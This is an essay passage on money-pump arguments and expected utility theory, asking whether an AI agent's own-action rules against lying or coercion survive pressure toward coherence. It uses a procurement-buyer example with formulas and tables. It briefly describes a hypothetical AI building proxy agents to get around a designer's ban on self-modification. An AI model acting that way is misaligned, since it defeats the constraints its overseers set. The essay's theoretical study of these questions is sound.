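# Money-pump arguments and AI agents with rules about their own actions

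## The argument that coherent choice turns rules into goals

In decision theory, a money-pump argument describes a series of trades that each look good to an agent with some odd pattern of preferences, but that together leave the agent poorer with nothing in return. Philosophers and economists use such arguments to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that a very capable AI system's choices will come to fit expected utility theory, whatever its designers intended, because such a system would not let itself lose money in this way.

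The prediction matters to anyone who wants an AI agent to keep rules such as "I do not lie" or "I do not coerce". These rules are about the agent's own actions, while most textbook examples of expected utility are about what the agent gets. If expected utility cannot accommodate such rules, an agent under pressure to be coherent might turn its rule into a goal about outcomes, and lying can sometimes serve such a goal.

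### A buyer that will not lie

Suppose an AI agent buys packaging for a manufacturer. The agent wants to save money for the manufacturer, which is its principal (the party on whose behalf it acts), and it will not lie. A supplier quotes $100,000 for a year's cardboard. The agent could invent a rival bid of $90,000, and it has good reason to think the supplier would then come down to $92,000. It asks for a discount without inventing the bid, gets none, and signs at $100,000.

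The buyer's wish to save money is an outcome-directed preference, a preference about how the world turns out, whoever or whatever brings it about. A glut of cardboard that lowered the price would please the buyer as much as its own hard bargaining. Its refusal to lie is an action-directed preference, a preference about what the agent itself does, apart from the consequences. This is easy to confuse with an outcome-directed preference related to honesty, such as wanting suppliers to hold true beliefs. An agent with that preference would be bothered if a supplier misread a price list without anyone's help, but the buyer in the example need not be.

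Action-directed preferences can be mild. Someone may dislike haggling and still haggle for $8,000. The buyer's refusal to lie is stricter. Philosophers would call it a constraint, a rule that forbids the agent from acting in a certain way even when doing so would lead to a better outcome.

Suppose the manufacturer also runs a freight agent, which is about to tell three lies to three haulage firms. The buyer can prevent this by telling one lie of its own, that head office has already signed a freight deal. If the buyer aims to reduce the number of lies in the world, it should tell the lie. That aim is agent-neutral, because it gives every agent the same thing to bring about. The rule "I do not lie" is agent-relative, because it gives each agent a different aim, which is to avoid its own lies. A buyer that follows this rule tells the truth, and the freight agent's three lies go ahead.

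### Utility and the four axioms

Expected utility theory starts from preferences, which are rankings: the buyer prefers one contract to another, or is indifferent between them. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Where the agent is unsure what will happen, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

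EU(X) = Σ P(o) · u(o)

Here X is the option, o is each outcome it might lead to, and P(o) and u(o) are that outcome's probability and utility. Suppose one supplier offers a guaranteed saving of $10,000, and another offers an even chance of saving $30,000 or nothing. If the buyer's utility equals the dollars saved, the gamble scores 15,000 and the sure thing 10,000, so the buyer takes the gamble. But utility need not match dollars. If the principal is $10,000 short in its budget, the buyer might give utility 0 to saving nothing, 0.8 to saving $10,000 and 1 to saving $30,000. The gamble then scores 0.5 and the sure thing 0.8, so the buyer takes the sure thing. The scale of these utilities is arbitrary, so doubling them all would not change any of the buyer's choices.

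In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, or axioms, will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. One common version of their theorem has four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Shown a cheap, slow contract and a dear, fast one, the buyer can rank them or call it a tie, but it cannot find them impossible to compare.
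- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, it likes X at least as well as Z. A buyer that puts Ohio cardboard level with or above Quebec cardboard, and Quebec level with or above Texas, must put Ohio level with or above Texas.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical. A buyer that prefers one supplier to another keeps that preference when a coin toss might cancel the order either way.
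- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. A buyer that would rather save $200 than $100, and would rather save $100 than lose its supplier, will accept some tiny risk of losing the supplier for the extra $100, and will refuse a large one.

In this work, "coherence" means having preferences that satisfy these axioms over a stated set of objects, such as contracts or sums of money. The words "as if" in the theorem mean that it describes the pattern of the buyer's choices, and the buyer need not contain a table of utilities. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that exploitation does not appear in the theorem, which only connects the axioms with a formula. Showing that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom takes a further argument, which money pumps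 are meant to supply.

### How a money pump works

The standard money pump exploits cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example about a job offer in 1955. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the higher rank makes up for slightly less money. But the salary gap between A and C is larger, so the candidate prefers C to A. The dean charges $20 a swap, and the candidate pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Each trade follows the candidate's preferences, but after all three the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

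If the candidate's preferences are real, the candidate can't just refuse to pay. Gustafsson argues that someone who prefers C to A prefers it by some margin, so some fee should be small enough to be worth paying. The fee need not be money. It can be any loss that the agent minds, such as wasted time.

Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing out to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. The dean's story does not meet this requirement. A candidate who looks ahead avoids the dean's simple scheme, but Gustafsson constructs other schemes that exploit even candidates who look ahead.

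The other axioms need their own money pumps. Yudkowsky (2017) adapts a well-known experiment, the Allais paradox, to build one for Independence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on why one might expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

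To turn this into a pump, Yudkowsky has the exploiter toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails a switch decides the prize. Setting A gives a certain $1 million, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A offers a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player, who prefers the latter, pays a penny to switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to switch back to A, ending up two cents poorer with the switch where it started. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost one cent for nothing. Leaving the switch alone would have been better either way. Decision theorists call a plan "dominated" when another available plan does better whatever happens.

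Gustafsson defends three of the four axioms, Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, with money pumps, but for Continuity offers only what the book describes as almost a money-pump argument. The weaker case for Continuity will matter for a buyer that would not lie at any price.

### The argument and where it came from

With these pieces in place, the argument against the buyer's rule runs as follows.

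1. A capable agent avoids exploitation.
2. Only an agent that maximises expected utility avoids exploitation.
3. A rule about the agent's own acts does not fit an agent that maximises expected utility.
4. So a capable agent that starts with such a rule will recast it as a preference over outcomes.

Premises 1 and 2 go back to Steve Omohundro, who presented the paper "The Basic AI Drives" at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he cites the expected utility theorem as showing that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation, which he defines as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy.

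Omohundro's argument that capable agents will avoid this starts from competition. In a market, rivals have a reason to look for your irrationalities and take your money, and natural selection does something similar to animals. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that are currently being exploited. Omohundro argues that an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself can instead consider every weakness it might have and remove them all in advance, if doing so does not take too many resources. *AI prediction case study 5*, a discussion of Omohundro's paper on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is exploitable, but denies that the theorem by itself shows that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

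In his essay, Yudkowsky mostly argues for premise 2, using worked examples like the coin and the switch, which he acknowledges are illustrations, not proofs. He is more cautious than Omohundro about premise 1. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but says a powerful machine's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to spot, so it will look coherent to them.

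Yudkowsky assumes the agent's goals and is mostly open about doing so. In one example, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend. If he cares only about saving as many lives as possible, his spending must fit some consistent price per life. Otherwise, he could have saved more people with the same money. Yudkowsky adds that logic alone does not show that Robert must have this goal. He might instead value a child's life at five times a pensioner's. In another example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has given up three apples for nothing, which is a loss only because she wants apples.

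The essay also considers someone who values the feeling of certainty while making a decision, apart from the decision's results. Yudkowsky allows that a person may simply value this, says that it does not fit the formalism, and asks whether a minute of comfort is really worth more than a chance at another $4 million. This is the closest the essay comes to discussing a preference about how one chooses, but it concerns an emotion about probabilities, which differs from a rule against lying.

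The essay contains neither premise 3 nor the conclusion. Readers add them, understandably, because its examples are all about pizzas, fruit, dollars and lives. If the buyer's utility function likewise covers only the contract and its price, signing at $92,000 scores higher than signing at $100,000, whether or not the agent lied to get the lower price. By that measure, the honest buyer has thrown away $8,000, which looks just like Omohundro's loss without compensating benefit. However, Omohundro's definition refers to the agent's own values, and Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A defender of the rule will want that description to include the lie. A critic will reply that this is too easy because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes, any history of behaviour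 is consistent with some utility function.

The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also has a gap. An agent whose rule does not fit could recast the rule as a goal, but it could also drop the rule, or keep it and remain exploitable. If it recasts the rule, it must choose an outcome to care about. The goal "fewer lies in the world" would require the buyer to deceive the freight agent, while "suppliers hold true beliefs" would permit a lie that corrected a bigger mistake.

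Omohundro does discuss one rule about an agent's own acts, but without using a money-pump argument. In an example from the talk, designers give an AI a revulsion to changing its own code. Omohundro expects the AI to treat the revulsion as another obstacle, and perhaps to build proxy agents that do the forbidden work for it. The worry is that an agent will pursue its other goals by getting around a rule that covers only what it does directly, and this would apply to coherent and incoherent agents alike.

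The four steps need different kinds of evidence. Testing whether only expected utility maximisers avoid exploitation requires stating the buyer's rule exactly and trying to pump it, first where the results of each act are certain, then where the buyer is unsure whether a statement is false, and then where the rule leaves some options unranked. Whether the rule fits a utility function depends on whether outcomes may include the agent's own acts, and on whose lies count and when. The conclusion that the agent will recast its rule is tested hardest when the buyer delegates, builds a successor or edits itself. Whether capable agents avoid exploitation at all depends partly on how they are trained, and experiments on language models can help to answer this.

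## Writing a rule against lying as a preference

The axioms of expected utility theory restrict how an agent may rank things, but not which things it ranks. Anyone who wants to write the buyer's rule as a preference must first decide what the buyer ranks. It could rank sums of money, signed contracts, or whole courses of events that include how it got the signature.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, which consists of its downstream effects, from its broad outcome, which also includes the act itself. If the buyer invents a rival bid, the narrow outcome is a year's cardboard at $92,000 and a supplier with a false belief, and the broad outcome also includes the buyer's lie. The supplier might instead come to believe in the same bid by misreading an old email, and drop its price to $92,000. The effects would be the same, so a utility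 function over narrow outcomes must give both cases the same number. A buyer that would welcome the supplier's mistake but will not invent a bid needs a utility function over broad outcomes.

Economists have studied preferences of this kind. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that a person's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, and holds that a theory of maximising behaviour should cover this.

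### Two formulas

Once outcomes include lies, a designer can attach a cost to them. Let m be the money the buyer saves, in thousands of dollars, and let each lie cost 50. There are two obvious ways to write the rule:

All-lies formula: U = m − 50 × (all lies in the world)

Own-lies formula: U = m − 50 × (my lies)

The two formulas agree in the packaging deal. Inventing the bid saves $8,000 and adds one lie, so it scores 8 − 50 = −42 on either formula, while honesty scores 0. These scores leave out lies that happen elsewhere whatever the buyer does, since those lower both options' scores equally. A designer who tested the buyer only on deals like this one could not tell which formula it was following.

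The freight agent example shows how they differ. Suppose the agent is about to tell two lies, the buyer can prevent both by telling one lie, and no money is at stake.

| Buyer's choice | Buyer's lies | Freight agent's lies | All-lies formula | Own-lies formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 2 | −100 | 0 |
| Lie | 1 | 0 | −50 | −50 |

A buyer lies under the all-lies formula but tells the truth under the own-lies formula. Increasing the weight does not help the all-lies buyer keep the rule. If each lie subtracted 5,000 from the score, honesty would score −10,000 and lying −5,000, so the buyer would have an even stronger reason to lie.

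The all-lies formula is agent-neutral, while the own-lies formula is agent-relative because "my" refers to whichever agent is using it. An agent can maximise either formula as a utility function, but only the all-lies formula turns the rule into a goal about the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the corresponding approach in ethics a "utilitarianism of rights", in which an agent tries to minimise rights violations the way a utilitarian tries to maximise happiness.

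The own-lies formula still lets enough money outweigh a lie. A lie that would save $60,000 scores 60 − 50 = 10, so the buyer tells it. The alternative is to give the rule lexical priority over money, so that no saving could justify a lie. The choice between the two matters most when the buyer is unsure what is true. The formula also adds together lies the buyer tells at different times, which matters if one lie now would prevent the buyer from telling several later.

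An agent-neutral formula can get closer to the rule if it singles out a particular kind of lie. Dougherty (2013) discusses a case with the same structure as the freight example, in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have each proposed that everyone should share the aim that nobody commits such a wrong in order to prevent more of them. For the buyer, this might become:

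U = m − 50 × (all lies) − 200 × (lies told to prevent other lies)

In the freight case, honesty now scores −100 and lying scores −50 − 200 = −250, so the buyer tells the truth. But suppose two other agents are each about to tell one lie to prevent two further lies, and the buyer can stop both agents by lying. If it stays honest, the other agents' two preventive lies score −500. If it lies, its own preventive lie scores −250 and the four lies that the others would have prevented score −200, for a total of −450. The buyer lies because it is still trying to reduce a total that includes other agents' lies.

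Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's proposal misses some features of constraints. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, objects that, other things being equal, each of us ought to prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. The own-lies formula includes this preference.

### Consequentialising the rule

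Philosophers use the term "consequentialising" for restating a moral rule as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. James Dreier's method is to count whatever the rule treats as relevant about an act as part of the act's consequences. If the rule forbids lying, the fact that someone has lied becomes a bad consequence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* describes a more mechanical version called the Footian Procedure. For each choice, the procedure ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. For the buyer, it would rank signing honestly at $100,000 above signing at $92,000 after a lie, without requiring any prior view about how bad lies are.

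Counting lies as bad does not by itself produce an agent-relative rule, since two lies are presumably worse than one. An agent-relative rule requires a ranking that varies with the person doing the ranking. The buyer can then rank an outcome in which the freight agent lies twice above one in which the buyer lies once, even if an onlooker would rank them the other way round. Hammerton (2020) credits Amartya Sen's 1982 article "Rights and Agency" with introducing such rankings after consequentialists had long neglected them.

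Portmore defends an agent-relative version. On this view, an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative whose prospect it ought to prefer. A prospect is the set of ways the world might go if the agent acted, each with its probability. Portmore holds that agents should care more about their own broken promises than about broken promises in general, but should still care somewhat about the latter. A buyer built on this model might have the formula:

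U = m − 50 × (my lies) − 1 × (all lies)

The buyer's own lie now carries a penalty of 51, because it counts in both terms, and another agent's lie carries a penalty of 1. With no money at stake, the buyer won't lie to prevent two lies by other agents, or even fifty, but will lie to prevent a hundred. Portmore welcomes this kind of result, and thinks it permissible to break a promise to help a friend move house if that would stop a million other people from breaking comparable promises. A designer who wants the buyer's honesty not to depend on what other agents do should leave out the last term.

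The own-lies formula is not consequentialist under Setiya's definition, which *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) quotes and criticises. The definition says that you should choose an act whose consequences you should prefer to the rest, and that a description of the consequences that never refers to you is enough to settle which ones you should prefer. The formula meets the first condition but not the second, because it has to identify which lies are your own. Expected utility theory has no counterpart to the second condition, so a buyer can satisfy its axioms while giving special weight to its own lies.

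### What Brown proved

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) set out to show that some moral theories cannot be rewritten in this way. The result might seem to count against the own-lies formula.

The model contains agents and possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to go. An agent i faces a finite, non-empty set A of worlds, one for each act open to it. A moral theory selects some subset of A, written Rᵢ(A), as the worlds that i may rightly choose. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, for every agent and every set, the right choices are the worlds at the top of the ranking. A theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions for all agents i and j and all sets A and B:

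- Agent Neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Two agents who face the same worlds may choose the same ones.
- No Moral Dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is not empty. The agent always has at least one right choice.
- Dominance: if x and y are both in A and both in B, and x is in Rᵢ(A) but y is not, then y is not in Rᵢ(B). Once y has been wrong in a choice where x was right, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Brown builds the ranking from pairwise choices. World y ranks at least as high as x if y is a right choice when x and y are the only options. Every pair has a right choice, so the ranking is complete. To show that it is transitive, suppose that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z ranks below x. Then z is wrong and x is right when they are the only options, so by Dominance z is wrong when all three are available. If y were right among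 the three, then by Dominance z would be wrong when y and z are the only options, but z is right in that case. So y is also wrong among the three, and by the same reasoning x is then wrong too. None of the three is right, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas.

The rule "I do not lie" violates Agent Neutrality. Suppose only the buyer lies in one world and only the freight agent lies in another. The rule requires the buyer to choose the second world over the first, and the freight agent to choose the first over the second. No single ranking of worlds gives both answers, so the rule cannot be consequentialised under Brown's definition.

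This does not prevent the buyer from having a utility function. The argument about pairs and triples concerns one agent at a time, and Brown uses Agent Neutrality only to show that the same ranking works for everyone. If the buyer's choices satisfy the other two conditions, the buyer has a complete and transitive ranking, and the freight agent can have a different one. Coherence arguments also concern one agent's preferences at a time. Premise 3 of the argument for recasting the rule says that a rule about the agent's own acts does not fit an agent that maximises expected utility. That premise is therefore false if outcomes may include the agent's acts. Brown's model leaves out probability, so the ranking alone does not guarantee Independence or Continuity, but the own-lies formula supplies numbers that the buyer can average, weighted by probability.

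Brown also considers a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent, such as "the buyer in this world" and "the freight agent in that one". This allows too many rankings, because no agent ever chooses between being the buyer in one world and being the freight agent in another, so those pairs can go in any order without changing what anyone should do. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent but give different agents different things to maximise.

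The other two conditions matter more to someone writing a rule for a single agent. Suppose the buyer must never lie and must never reveal a sealed bid, and an auditor asks about the bid in a way that means even silence would reveal it. If both prohibitions are absolute, every option is wrong, and the rules give no way to choose between them. The encyclopedia entry reports two replies to such cases. Dreier holds that a theory that produces them is implausible anyway. Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option ranks below another. That would be a poor solution for an artificial agent, because the dean in Gustafsson's story about the professor's contract exploited just such a ranking. Giving each kind of breach a finite penalty avoids the problem, because some option will then be the least bad.

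Brown's simplest example of a theory that fails Dominance is a rule to accept anything at least 80% as good as the best option. If a buyer with this rule can save $120,000, $100,000 or $80,000, it may choose either of the first two but not the third, which is less than 80% of $120,000 ($96,000). If the options are instead $100,000, $80,000 and $60,000, it may choose $80,000. Choosing $80,000 is therefore wrong in the first case and right in the second, although $100,000 is available in both.

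A badly drafted honesty rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the buyer refuses to exaggerate when its only alternative is to tell the truth, but accepts exaggeration as a compromise when it could also forge a document. A manager could then get it to exaggerate just by mentioning forgery. No fixed ranking of the three acts fits this pattern. A rule that treats every lie as a lie, regardless of the other options, avoids this weakness.

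Brown and other philosophers disagree partly about what should count as consequentialising. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think any plausible theory can take a consequentialist form. Dreier and Portmore allow each agent its own ranking, so Brown's first condition is not an obstacle for them.

### Whether a rule in a utility function is still a rule

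A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results, may think that the own-lies formula gives the buyer the wrong reason for refusing to lie. On this view, the buyer should refuse because lying to the supplier is wrong, not because −42 is less than 0.

Muñoz develops a version of this worry. Muñoz argues that consequentialism seems compelling because we naturally think that acting is just producing an outcome, which makes it hard to see how an act with the best outcome could be wrong. But someone who consequentialises a rule against killing says that killing one person is worse than letting five die, even though fewer people end up dead. This makes the kind of act matter apart from its effects, which undermines the view of action that made consequentialism attractive. Muñoz thinks that some reasons for action, such as "I made a promise" or "they have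 a right", are responses to the situation and do not come from the results of the act.

According to Muñoz, Paul Hurley objects that the attractive idea behind consequentialism is ambiguous. It may mean that doing the best act is always permissible, which is hard to deny, but deontologists can accept that too. It may instead mean that doing the act with the best outcome is always permissible, which is consequentialist but no longer obvious. The buyer could regard honesty as its best act without regarding a world where it is honest and the contract is overpriced as the best world.

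Portmore replies that even people who believe in strict rules need to give agents ends, meaning things to aim at. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still feel some regret, which makes sense if keeping promises was one of their ends. People should also save a life when no rule is at stake, which makes sense if saving lives is an end. Portmore thinks that once these ends are properly weighted, separate rules add nothing to our verdicts about which acts are permissible. An end can also be the act itself, as when a person runs just to run. In the same way, the buyer could treat not lying as an end in itself.

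Portmore's reply convincingly defends the formula, but it doesn't fully answer the deontologist's complaint. Portmore accepts that giving an end lexical priority could produce the same verdicts as a strict rule while explaining them differently. With lexical priority, the act is wrong because it defeats the agent's most important end, whereas under a strict rule it is wrong because nobody may do such a thing in pursuit of any end.

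Whether a formula reproduces the buyer's choices is a separate question from whether it gives the buyer's reason for them. Dreier thinks the second question has no substance when two moral theories agree on every possible act, because they would then be two notations for the same facts, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Many critics disagree. An old objection, going back to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, is that broken promises are bad only because breaking them is wrong, so a theory that explains the wrongness by the badness has the explanation backwards.

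Muñoz directs the argument at people who adopt consequentialism because they find it compelling, and explicitly sets aside those who consequentialise for practical reasons. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for example, consequentialises in order to apply decision theory to a deontological theory when information is incomplete. A designer who writes down the own-lies formula to predict or control the buyer's choices is doing something similar, and need not claim that the formula explains why lying is wrong.

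A buyer's reason for not lying can still matter to a designer in practice, because nobody observes the buyer in every possible case. Suppose two buyers have never lied, one because the company manual forbids it and the other because suppliers are entitled to the truth. The own-lies formula fits both records perfectly. If the company deletes that page of the manual, the first buyer may start inventing bids while the second remains honest. Their choices across all possible cases always differed, but the recorded cases didn't show it.

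### A rule against coercion

The same two formulas can express "I do not coerce" if they count acts of coercion instead of lies, though it is difficult to decide what counts as coercion. As before, the formulas give different answers when one act of coercion by the buyer would prevent two by others.

On the usual understanding, the buyer lies if it asserts something it believes to be false in order to deceive the supplier, whether or not the supplier believes it. Coercion depends more on the victim's circumstances. Suppose the buyer threatens to turn a supplier's other customers against it unless it cuts its price by $8,000. A supplier whose other customers are loyal can ignore the threat, so it has not been coerced. A supplier whose other customers would all leave may have no acceptable choice except to give in, in which case the same threat has coerced it.

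So the description of the act already includes part of the outcome, as it does in other familiar prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that a killing requires a death, but that a death by itself involves no agency. An agent kills someone only if it causes the death by something it willed. On some views, the rule covers only deaths that the agent also intended. A rule against killing can therefore mention a result and still be a rule about what the agent does.

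A workable rule against coercion needs a similar causal link. If the rule said only that the buyer must not close a deal with a supplier that has no acceptable alternative, the buyer could break it even with an ordinary offer. This would happen if the freight agent had already driven away the supplier's other customers and the supplier accepted. Under a better definition, the buyer coerces a supplier if it gets its way by making refusal worse for the supplier than it would otherwise have been, so that no acceptable alternative remains. Driving away the other customers would then count against the freight agent rather than the buyer.

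The phrase "than it would otherwise have been" requires a comparison with something that never happened. Portmore describes a sniper who shoots a man carrying a gun into a school. If a rule forbids killing people unless it is necessary to protect others, whether the sniper broke it depends on what the man would have done if he had lived, and there may be no fact of the matter. Similarly, whether the buyer makes the supplier worse off by threatening to cancel a contract depends on whether the buyer would have renewed it anyway. An outcome description that lists only the final price and the words exchanged omits what would have happened otherwise, so the designer has to add it or specify a baseline, such as the terms of the previous year's contract.

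The designer also needs to define "acceptable" carefully. If an acceptable alternative is one that keeps the supplier solvent, the formula doesn't penalize a threat that would leave the supplier barely solvent, so a buyer looking for savings has a reason to make threats of that size. The designer could replace the fixed penalty of 50 with one that grows with the loss the buyer threatens to impose. The buyer would then have to weigh the supplier's potential losses, but only those that the buyer itself threatened to cause.

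## Building a money pump and running it against the rule

The own-lies formula ranks whole courses of events, including any lies in them. A ranking like this can be tested with a money pump, which takes five steps to build.

1. Fix the ranking. Write down how the agent ranks every way things could end, counting everything it cares about, and do not revise the ranking during the test.
2. Draw the decision tree. At each fork either the agent chooses or chance decides. Label every end point with everything that appears in the ranking. For the buyer, that means the contract, the fees and the buyer's own lies.
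3. Tell the agent the whole tree, including the offers it will get only if it accepts or refuses earlier ones.
4. Let the agent choose at each fork.
5. Compare the end point it reached with the others it could have reached, using the ranking from step 1.

Popular versions often skip step 3, as the dean's story did. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice*, Alex has the same kind of cyclic preferences about computers. He accepts three unanticipated offers to swap computers for a dollar each, and ends up with his original computer and $97 of his $100.

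The comparison in step 5 also needs care. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson counts an agent as exploited only if it pays for something it could have kept for free by turning down every offer. Doing worse than it would have under some other available plan is not enough. Suppose someone makes you an endless series of offers, each of which gives you more money, but will take it all back and charge a fee if you never stop accepting. Wherever you stop, you would have made more by stopping one offer later. This is true of anyone who prefers more money to less, so it can't be a sign of bad preferences.

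An agent can play a tree in three main ways. A naive agent treats each offer as if it were the last. (Decision theorists usually call this "myopic" choice, and keep "naive" for an agent that picks the best whole plan at the start without asking whether it will stick to it.) An agent with foresight works out what it would choose at the last fork, uses that prediction to choose at the fork before it, and so on back to the start. A resolute agent picks a plan with a good end point and keeps to it, even at forks where it would otherwise choose differently.

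### Contracts P, Q and R

Suppose the buyer holds contract P, which is worth 100 to the manufacturer (values and fees are in thousands of dollars). A broker offers to swap P for contract Q, worth 110, for a fee of 1. If the buyer accepts, the broker offers to swap Q for contract R, worth 120, for another 1. But R's supplier will then ask the buyer to confirm a rival bid that does not exist. The buyer can lie and keep R, or pay the broker 1 more to return to P. The table shows each course's score under the own-lies formula, which subtracts 50 for each lie the buyer tells.

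| Course | Final contract | Fees | Buyer's lies | Money | Own-lies score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Q | P | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Take Q, refuse R | Q | 1 | 0 | 109 | 109 |
| Take R and lie | R | 2 | 1 | 118 | 68 |
| Take R, then return to P | P | 3 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

A naive buyer starts with P and 100. It pays 1 for Q because Q is worth 10 more than P, then pays 1 for R because R is worth 10 more than Q. When the supplier asks about the rival bid, the buyer won't lie, so it pays 1 more and returns to P. It has told no lies but has 97 left, and it could have kept the 100 by refusing to deal with the broker.

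A buyer with foresight reasons backward from the supplier's question. It knows it would not lie, so taking R would leave it with 97, while refusing R would leave it with 109. It therefore takes Q and stops. A resolute buyer also gets 109, by planning to stop at Q and keeping to that plan.

Alex has cyclic preferences and the naive buyer does not, even though the buyer's 97 looks like Alex's $97. The buyer's preferences appear cyclic (Q over P, R over Q, and P over R) only if "R" stands for two different things. The buyer would prefer an honest R to Q, but the R in the tree is one that the buyer can keep only by lying, and the buyer ranks it below both Q and P.

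A control confirms that missing foresight, not the rule, caused the loss. The control replaces the supplier's question with a storage charge of 50 and gives the tree to an agent that cares only about money. Keeping R would now leave this agent with 68, so a naive version pays to return to P and ends with 97. A version with foresight stops at Q with 109. The numbers are the same as before, although this agent has no rule against lying.

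This result holds for any finite tree without chance, as long as the buyer keeps a single ranking of the end points from best to worst. At the last fork on each branch, a buyer with foresight takes the best end point available. One fork earlier, it takes the branch that leads to the best of those end points. The same reasoning applies at every earlier fork, so the buyer reaches the best end point in the whole tree. The own-lies formula gives every end point a number, so no tree of this kind can pump a buyer that follows the formula and looks ahead.

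### The price of the rule

Now suppose the buyer can sign an honest contract worth 100 or tell one lie and get a contract worth 130. It signs the honest one because its ranking subtracts 50 for a lie, which leaves the dishonest contract at 130 − 50 = 80. The buyer got the best available result by its own ranking, so nobody has exploited it. Someone who looks only at the money will think the buyer wasted 30, but it gave up the 30 to avoid lying, just as a customer might pay extra for fast delivery.

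Following the honesty rule can be expensive, and other parties may be able to raise the price. Suppose a supplier with no competitors tells the buyer to confirm a falsehood or pay 10 more. The honest buyer pays, but this isn't a money pump, because the buyer couldn't have kept both its money and its honesty by walking away. The supplier could put similar pressure on an agent with no honesty rule by threatening to deliver late. Still, the manufacturer should know that the rule could cost up to 50 per lie avoided under the own-lies formula, and any amount if the rule has lexical priority.

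Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, similarly defends AI systems with absolute constraints. Barrington accepts that money-pump arguments show that such a system will sometimes bring about a worse outcome than it could have. But the system does not judge its acts only by their outcomes, so it is not worse off by its own standards if it refuses to violate a duty in exchange for more value.

This reply works for the choice between 100 and 130, but not for every loss. The naive buyer that ended with 97 could have had 100 without lying. Both outcomes did equally well on duty, and in Barrington's model value decides between such acts, so the missing 3 is a loss even for an absolutist.

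One of Barrington's examples shows the limits of the reply more clearly. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would result in many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling the trigger would only scare her. Barrington assumes that a 1% risk of killing is small enough to be permissible, so Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet if Ronnie knew whether the chamber in place was loaded, he should not pull the trigger in either case.

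Suppose a machine holds the revolver and is set not to fire. Ronnie pays a cent to set it to fire. Then he learns which chamber is in place and pays another cent to cancel. The gun never fires, so he has kept his duty exactly as well as if he had left the machine alone, but he is two cents poorer. Barrington's reply does not excuse this loss. Ronnie would have saved the two cents by looking ahead, but Gustafsson's pumps for Independence exploit such reversals even in agents that do look ahead.

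### Pumps that catch an agent with foresight

Foresight protects a buyer that has a single ranking, but a badly written rule may not provide one. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes how cycles can arise when one consideration takes priority but small differences in it do not count. Suppose you care more about the look of a lawn than about saving time. One more walk across the grass saves time and does no visible damage, so you always prefer one more crossing. But many crossings would ruin the lawn, and you would prefer none to that.

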